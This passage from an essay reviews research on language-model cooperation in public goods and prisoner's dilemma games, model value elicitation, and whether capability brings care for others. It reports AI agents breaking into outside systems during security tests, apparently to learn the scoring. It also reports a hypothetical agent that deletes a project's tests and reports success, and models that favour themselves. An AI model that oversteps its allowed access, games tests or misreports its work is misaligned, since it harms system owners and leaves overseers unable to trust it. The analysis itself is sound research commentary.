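Letting the agents reason for longer raised the hungry community's survival rate to 27.5 per cent, or 11 of 40 runs, but in all 11 the community survived by reducing its membership. Giving it a stock of food at the start worked equally well, and ten of those 11 successful communities kept all five members by sharing the food. Greater wealth, unlike longer reasoning, therefore made it possible to keep everyone. This is encouraging about how rich civilisations might treat humans, but only if they count us as members.

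### When agents think for longer

Games played only once may be a better test of concern, because a model that cooperates in one can't be protecting its own future harvests. In a public goods game, each player can keep some money or put it into a pot that grows and is then divided equally. The group does best if everyone gives, but each player does best by keeping the money and taking a share of what the others gave. Several researchers have compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

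Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared four pairs of models in six games, with 100 trials for each model in each game. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, the reasoning version in every pair cooperated less often, though the gap varied widely.

| Ordinary model | Times it cooperated | Reasoning version | Times it cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
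| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 | DeepSeek R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 96 |

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break a public goods decision into steps. It contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent of the time after 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one five-step example the last was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which already favours not contributing.

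They then put models in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-o1 groups earned an average of 740 points, while all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by letting them contribute, but the more copies of o1 a group contained, the less the group earned overall. So the extra reasoning didn't even make o1 good at being selfish, or it would have found a way to earn more than 740 points.

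*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a 15-round game with seven agents, who could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Each agent had 20 tokens to contribute or keep in each round. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment, while the reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4. People enforced cooperation mostly with punishments, whereas the models used mostly rewards.

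It is less clear that reasoning itself caused the selfishness. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran another reasoning model, o3-mini, at low, medium and high effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The last figure comes from a single run, so it may not mean much. Reasoning models also differ from ordinary ones in their training, not just in how long they think.

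Studies of newer models have produced conflicting results. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in games played once, whether or not they reasoned first. A later paper, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), also tested games played once, and eight of its nine models defected essentially every time. The exception was GPT-4o, by far the oldest. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 69 to 71.5 per cent for four Anthropic models and 1.5 to 6.3 per cent for two small new OpenAI models, compared with about 37 per cent for people. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was among the eight that defected in the second study, so a model's behaviour probably depends a good deal on how researchers describe the game.

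Defecting in a game is also weak evidence of callousness. A capable model may recognise the prisoner's dilemma as a textbook problem and give the textbook answer, and nobody suffers when another language model loses some points. Cooperation is weak evidence of care for the same reasons. The games do show that more capable models don't reliably give up points for strangers.

Contracts and neutral mediators were the best at restoring cooperation in *CoopEval*, while cooperation from repeated play broke down badly when partners kept changing. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, some models switched from defecting to cooperating once they learned that the other player was 60 to 80 per cent similar to them. This makes some sense, because if the other player reasons as you do, your own choice is evidence of what it will choose. But neither contracts nor similarity would give a superintelligence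 a reason to cooperate with beetles, which can't sign agreements and don't reason much like it.

de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, some generous and some exploitative. The reasoning models, which included Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, based their choices mainly on the partner's play and reputation. They also cooperated almost uniformly in a control game where cooperating was always the better choice, so they seem to have understood the payoffs. In the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate, some kept cooperating and others systematically defected. The last round is the closest these games come to the position of a mind with nothing to fear, and there the most capable models disagreed.

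A longer memory doesn't reliably help either. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B, answering without a reasoning step, cooperated in 99 per cent of prisoner's dilemma rounds when shown one earlier round and 25 per cent when shown 80. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time in both cases. So long experience, which also brings more grievances, doesn't always teach forgiveness, though people who expect very old civilisations to be gentle tend to hope it does.

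### Asking models what they value

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked AI models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then looked for a scale of value that would explain the answers. The preferences of larger, more capable models were more consistent and more like one another's. This is probably the closest thing yet to direct evidence that values converge as minds become more capable.

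But the values the models converged on were not especially caring. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o placed different values on human lives in different countries, and valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. A forced choice may exaggerate such differences, because a nearly indifferent model still has to pick one side. But if these answers do reflect settled values, growing agreement among models should not reassure the people they rank low.

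Language models tend to express pro-environmental views. Jochen Hartmann and colleagues put 630 political statements to ChatGPT in 2023 and found its answers had a pro-environmental, left-libertarian slant. Results on animals are more mixed. In *Speciesism in AI* (2025), Monika Jotautaitė and colleagues found that models reliably recognised statements that discriminated against animals but seldom condemned them. The models often justified harm to farmed animals while refusing to justify the same harm to other animals. They expressed slightly less prejudice against animals than people did, but were more likely than people to choose saving one human over several animals.

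Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models were responding to mental ability rather than species. When an animal and a human had equal abilities, the models showed no preference, and when the animal was more capable, they tended to favour it. This rule favours humans because we are the cleverest animals on Earth. A superintelligence that followed it would be cleverer than us and might rank us far below itself.

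Stated values can also change very easily. Rehm gave agents a law that would expel one named member of the community and varied a short note attached to it. Agents voted for their own removal 2.5 per cent of the time with one sentence of framing and 91 per cent of the time with another. It is hard to say what such an agent ultimately cares about, if anything. The agents also favoured themselves. One model, Qwen 3.5 122B, approved its own proposals 85 per cent of the time when they would expel somebody else and 3 per cent of the time when they would expel their author.

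### Why the models' agreement counts for little

Even if every new model answered moral questions in the same caring way, we could not count each one as a separate mind that had reached the same conclusion, because the models are far from independent. Their makers train them on much the same human writing, by similar methods, and then reward them for being helpful and inoffensive. This makes language models an even worse test of moral convergence than human societies, which have copied and conquered one another. If Heylighen is right that the models absorb human values along with human knowledge, they may agree mostly because they learned those values from us.

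There is a standard way to estimate how much such agreement is worth. If *n* measurements all share a correlation of ρ, averaging them is only as informative as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.9, this comes to 20/18.1, or about 1.1. Twenty models that agreed because of their shared training would therefore tell us little more than one model would.

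Models' values become more alike as the models become more capable, but this is weak evidence about minds that learned from different material, because larger models may simply learn the same material more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that overlapping training data explained the convergence they found. A fairer test would train models on very different texts, some with hardly any moral discussion, and check whether their values converged as their abilities grew. The experimenters would also have to avoid rewarding all the models for the same behaviour.

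Disagreement between models is more informative, because shared training text should make them agree. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that models from different companies had become alike in competitive games but differed 48-fold in how often they cooperated. It suggests that the models learned competitive play from the logical and mathematical content they all share. Cooperation varied largely by company and model generation. If capability alone produced concern, models with similar abilities should not differ so much. Each company's training choices seem more likely to explain how cooperative its models are.

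### Care that somebody put there

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission during security tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged that the best-known attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test was scored. The agents were very capable and did not show restraint, so the incidents count against the idea that restraint simply comes with ability. They are much weaker evidence of what the agents valued. The agents' assigned task was to break into systems, and an agent could do the same damage because it misjudged where the test ended, because its training had rewarded high scores, or because it didn't care whose computers they were.

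Chang thinks wisdom "must be installed, not deduced". He describes an agent that is told to clean up a software project, deletes the project's tests and any inconvenient files, and reports success. The agent is intelligent enough to carry out the task but doesn't consider what it should leave alone. To address failures of this kind, he proposes a separate layer that checks any plan before a system acts on it. The layer would assess what time span the plan covers, whose interests it takes into account, and which losses would be irreversible.

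Chang relies partly on the orthogonality thesis, which shows that an intelligent system can lack good goals, but not that it usually will. His better evidence is that flattery, invented facts and unsafe use of tools have persisted through several generations of increasingly capable models. He allows that a system trained on human deliberation may pick up wise habits without such a layer, and doubts only that they would hold up in unfamiliar situations or under pressure. The agents that managed a pool well until one of them became king give his doubt some support.

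*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* proposes that AI systems develop a sense of self and empathy as well as submit to oversight, and that people help shape their values. It traces mammals' morality to the care of offspring, which gradually widened to mates, relatives and groups. An AI has no such ancestry, so its concern for others would have to come from somewhere else. The paper adds that humans can still influence how superintelligence turns out, unlike gorillas, which had no way to influence how humans did.

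If people can design care into an AI, they can also leave it out or extend it only to themselves. A layer like Chang's would protect a forest on another planet only if someone had designed it to count that forest's interests.
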